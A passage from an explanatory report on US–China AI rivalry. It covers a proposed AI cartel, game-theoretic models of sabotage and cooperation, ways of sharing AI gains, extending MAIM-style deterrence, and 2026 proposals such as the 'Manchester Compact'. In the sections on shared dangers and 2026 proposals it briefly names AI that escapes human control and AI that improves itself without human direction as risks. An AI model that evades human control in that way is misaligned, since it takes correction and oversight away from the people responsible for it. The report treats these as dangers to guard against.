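The conditions for a cartel are demanding. Vaynman and Volpe say it could work only if no country could keep a secret lead for long, cheating brought little advantage, and the rules did not expose company secrets. They assume that American and Chinese AI will stay roughly level. If one country pulled far ahead, it would have more to gain by cheating and less need for the other's cooperation. This is a strong reason to form the cartel early, while neither side knows who will lead.

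Membership could also cause trouble. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, one of the models for the proposed cartel, kept sensitive technology from India until it granted an exemption in 2008. China would probably see a cartel that left it out as another attempt to exclude it, however useful the cartel's technical rules were.

### When cooperation pays

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to model the choices facing the United States and China. The simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Mutual cooperation produces the most growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. The numbers in this table are only an illustration of such a game, with the American payoff first:

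| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever China does, the United States gets 1 more by sabotaging, and the same is true for China. So both sabotage and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each would get if neither did.

Cooperation is often easier when a game like this is repeated, because a country that cheats loses the later benefits of cooperation. If both countries value next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's, permanent cooperation is worth 30, while cheating once and facing mutual sabotage from then on is worth only 13. But Root finds that repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that come with AGI all add to the instability in his models.

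A wonder weapon can spoil cooperation by leaving a country's rival unable to punish it for cheating. Using the numbers in the table, suppose that cheating gives a country some chance of gaining a weapon that brings it 10 a year from then on. Once that chance exceeds 21 percent, cheating is worth more than 30. AI short of superintelligence seems less likely to produce such a weapon in one step. A lead that grew slowly would leave the follower able to retaliate for longer, so cooperation might last longer.

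Root finds that cooperation could also be possible when the race endangers both countries, such as through accidents, misuse or AI that escapes human control. In the table, sabotage always gains a country 1. If sabotage also added a 6 percent chance of a disaster in which each country lost 20, the saboteur's average loss from that risk would be 1.2, more than the gain, and both countries would prefer to cooperate. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND study, likewise makes the decision to race depend on how a government weighs the gains from being first against the risks.

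Economic dominance is a different sort of danger because it benefits the leading country and hurts the one behind. It becomes a shared danger only if it might lead to war. Root's path to cooperation would therefore work only if the leading country believed that its own success could provoke an attack. Its politicians may find that hard to accept if they see their country's growth as peaceful.

### Sharing the gains

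A leader could also make its dominance more tolerable by sharing the benefits. In the worked example of Fearon's model, the declining state attacked because peace would leave it with 30 percent of the prize after the first year. A guarantee of one third would have prevented the war, and the rising state would have been better off giving up that share than fighting. But because of the commitment problem, no such promise about later years would have been credible.

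Ronald Reagan made the Soviet Union an offer of this kind at the 1986 Reykjavik summit, promising to share American missile defenses once they worked. Gorbachev answered that he could not take this seriously from a country that would not even share dairy equipment.

Early transfers avoid the problem because the leader hands over something before it gets far ahead. The United States might license chip designs to the weaker country or help build power plants and data centers there, where they would be hard to take back. Transfers can also reduce the shift in power. In the example, a transfer that kept the rising state's chance of victory below about 57 percent would have preserved the peace.

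One objection to early transfers is that they strengthen a possible enemy. Mueller accepts that sharing technology can reduce a rival's suspicions, but he warns that it also tends to increase the rival's ability to attack. American export controls currently restrict such transfers, and a president who reversed them would have to persuade Congress that reducing the risk of war justified strengthening China.

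Shared ownership would let the leading country keep its technology at home. If Chinese investors or the Chinese government owned part of the American AI industry, their income would rise with American growth and wouldn't depend on later American generosity. Even a small stake could be worth a lot. If the American economy grew 32-fold, 3 percent of its output would nearly equal its entire output today.

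But the host government can freeze or seize a foreign stake. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, which Chinese officials will remember. Jointly owned data centers would be harder to seize if some of them stood in China or in a neutral country. Mueller suggests that even a multinational project without China might reassure Chinese leaders a little if they expected America's partners to restrain Washington.

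He also advises governments to continue rewards only as long as the other side behaves well. A benefit that the leader can cut off gives the follower a reason to keep the peace, but it also gives the leader a new means of coercion. Making the benefit irrevocable would make the follower safer but leave it with less reason to cooperate afterward. Trading in small installments would help, perhaps a shipment of chips every few months in return for another round of inspections, because neither side would lose much if the other stopped.

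A more radical kind of reassurance is for the leader to leave some of its AI infrastructure open to attack, so that its rival could punish it for misbehaving. Mueller lists this as a possibility but doubts it would be easy, since the American AI industry is huge and many private firms own it. Leaving infrastructure exposed would also undo part of what Rideout is meant to achieve. As Mueller puts it, "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure."

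Sharing the benefits of AI gives a country that is behind in AI more to lose from war, but it does less to reassure a government that mainly fears coercion. Such a government could become several times richer and still be unable to stop a rival's navy, so it would probably want some of the benefits in a form that helped it defend itself.

### Extending MAIM to economic and military dominance

The proposals so far leave a country free to grow as fast as it can. MAIM could limit the size of a lead directly if states threatened to sabotage any rival that got too far ahead, even one without a superintelligence project. This would close the gap in the strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues, but it would also remove much of the justification for sabotage.

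Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to threaten projects they see as imminent threats to their survival. Fast growth is rarely an imminent threat, because there is no single point at which a country stops being safe. Destroying ordinary data centers would also disrupt payments, hospital records and deliveries, hurting people who had no part in the threat, including foreign customers whose governments might otherwise have stayed neutral. The laws of war permit attacks only on objects that contribute to military action, and a data center that schedules deliveries is a much more doubtful target than one that controls drones.

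Such an attack would also be hard to contain. A state that sabotages a training run can stop attacking once the run stops, but a state trying to hold back a whole economy would have to keep attacking, as in RAND's economic model. The victim could not end those attacks by canceling a project.

Retaliation in kind might not deter a follower either. Mueller and his RAND colleagues compare this to chess, where a losing player may gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen. If both countries lost half their data centers, the one that relied more on AI would suffer more. The leader would be tempted to retaliate in some other way, perhaps by attacking ships or blockading ports, so the fighting could spread well beyond AI.

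A narrower extension is easier to defend. Rivals could agree on limits for specific weapons and on what would happen if somebody exceeded them, starting with inspections and trade penalties. A drone factory is at least a plausible military target, and spies have a better chance of counting its output than of judging the purpose of a data center. But both sides would have to accept the limits in advance, because a limit that one state announced for its rival's drones would look like an ultimatum.

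### What governments proposed in 2026

Official proposals in 2026 dealt mostly with accidents and loss of control. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes the "Manchester Compact" that Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20. It would require that people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, that developers report risks and incidents, that independent experts check developers' work, and that AI is kept from bad actors.

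None of this limits how far ahead one country may get or what it may do with its lead, but the compact could still have an indirect effect. Prime Minister Andy Burnham is particularly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction. If enforceable rules on human control slowed that process, they would also slow the self-reinforcing research behind nearly all the hundredfold gaps in Sytsma's simulations. Independent checks might also give governments practice in examining advanced AI without taking its secrets, a skill the AI cartel would need.

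The United States and China have taken smaller steps together. Besides the channel for AI incidents, Trump and Xi agreed at their September summit to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. Despite its name, the dialogue may also cover weaker AI, because the White House said the two leaders had chosen "super intelligence" to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

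*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held these talks while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. His public stance may make an agreement harder to justify to voters and easier for a later president to abandon. Crisis communications need less trust than weapons limits, since both governments gain from learning quickly that a crashed drone or a failed data center was an accident.
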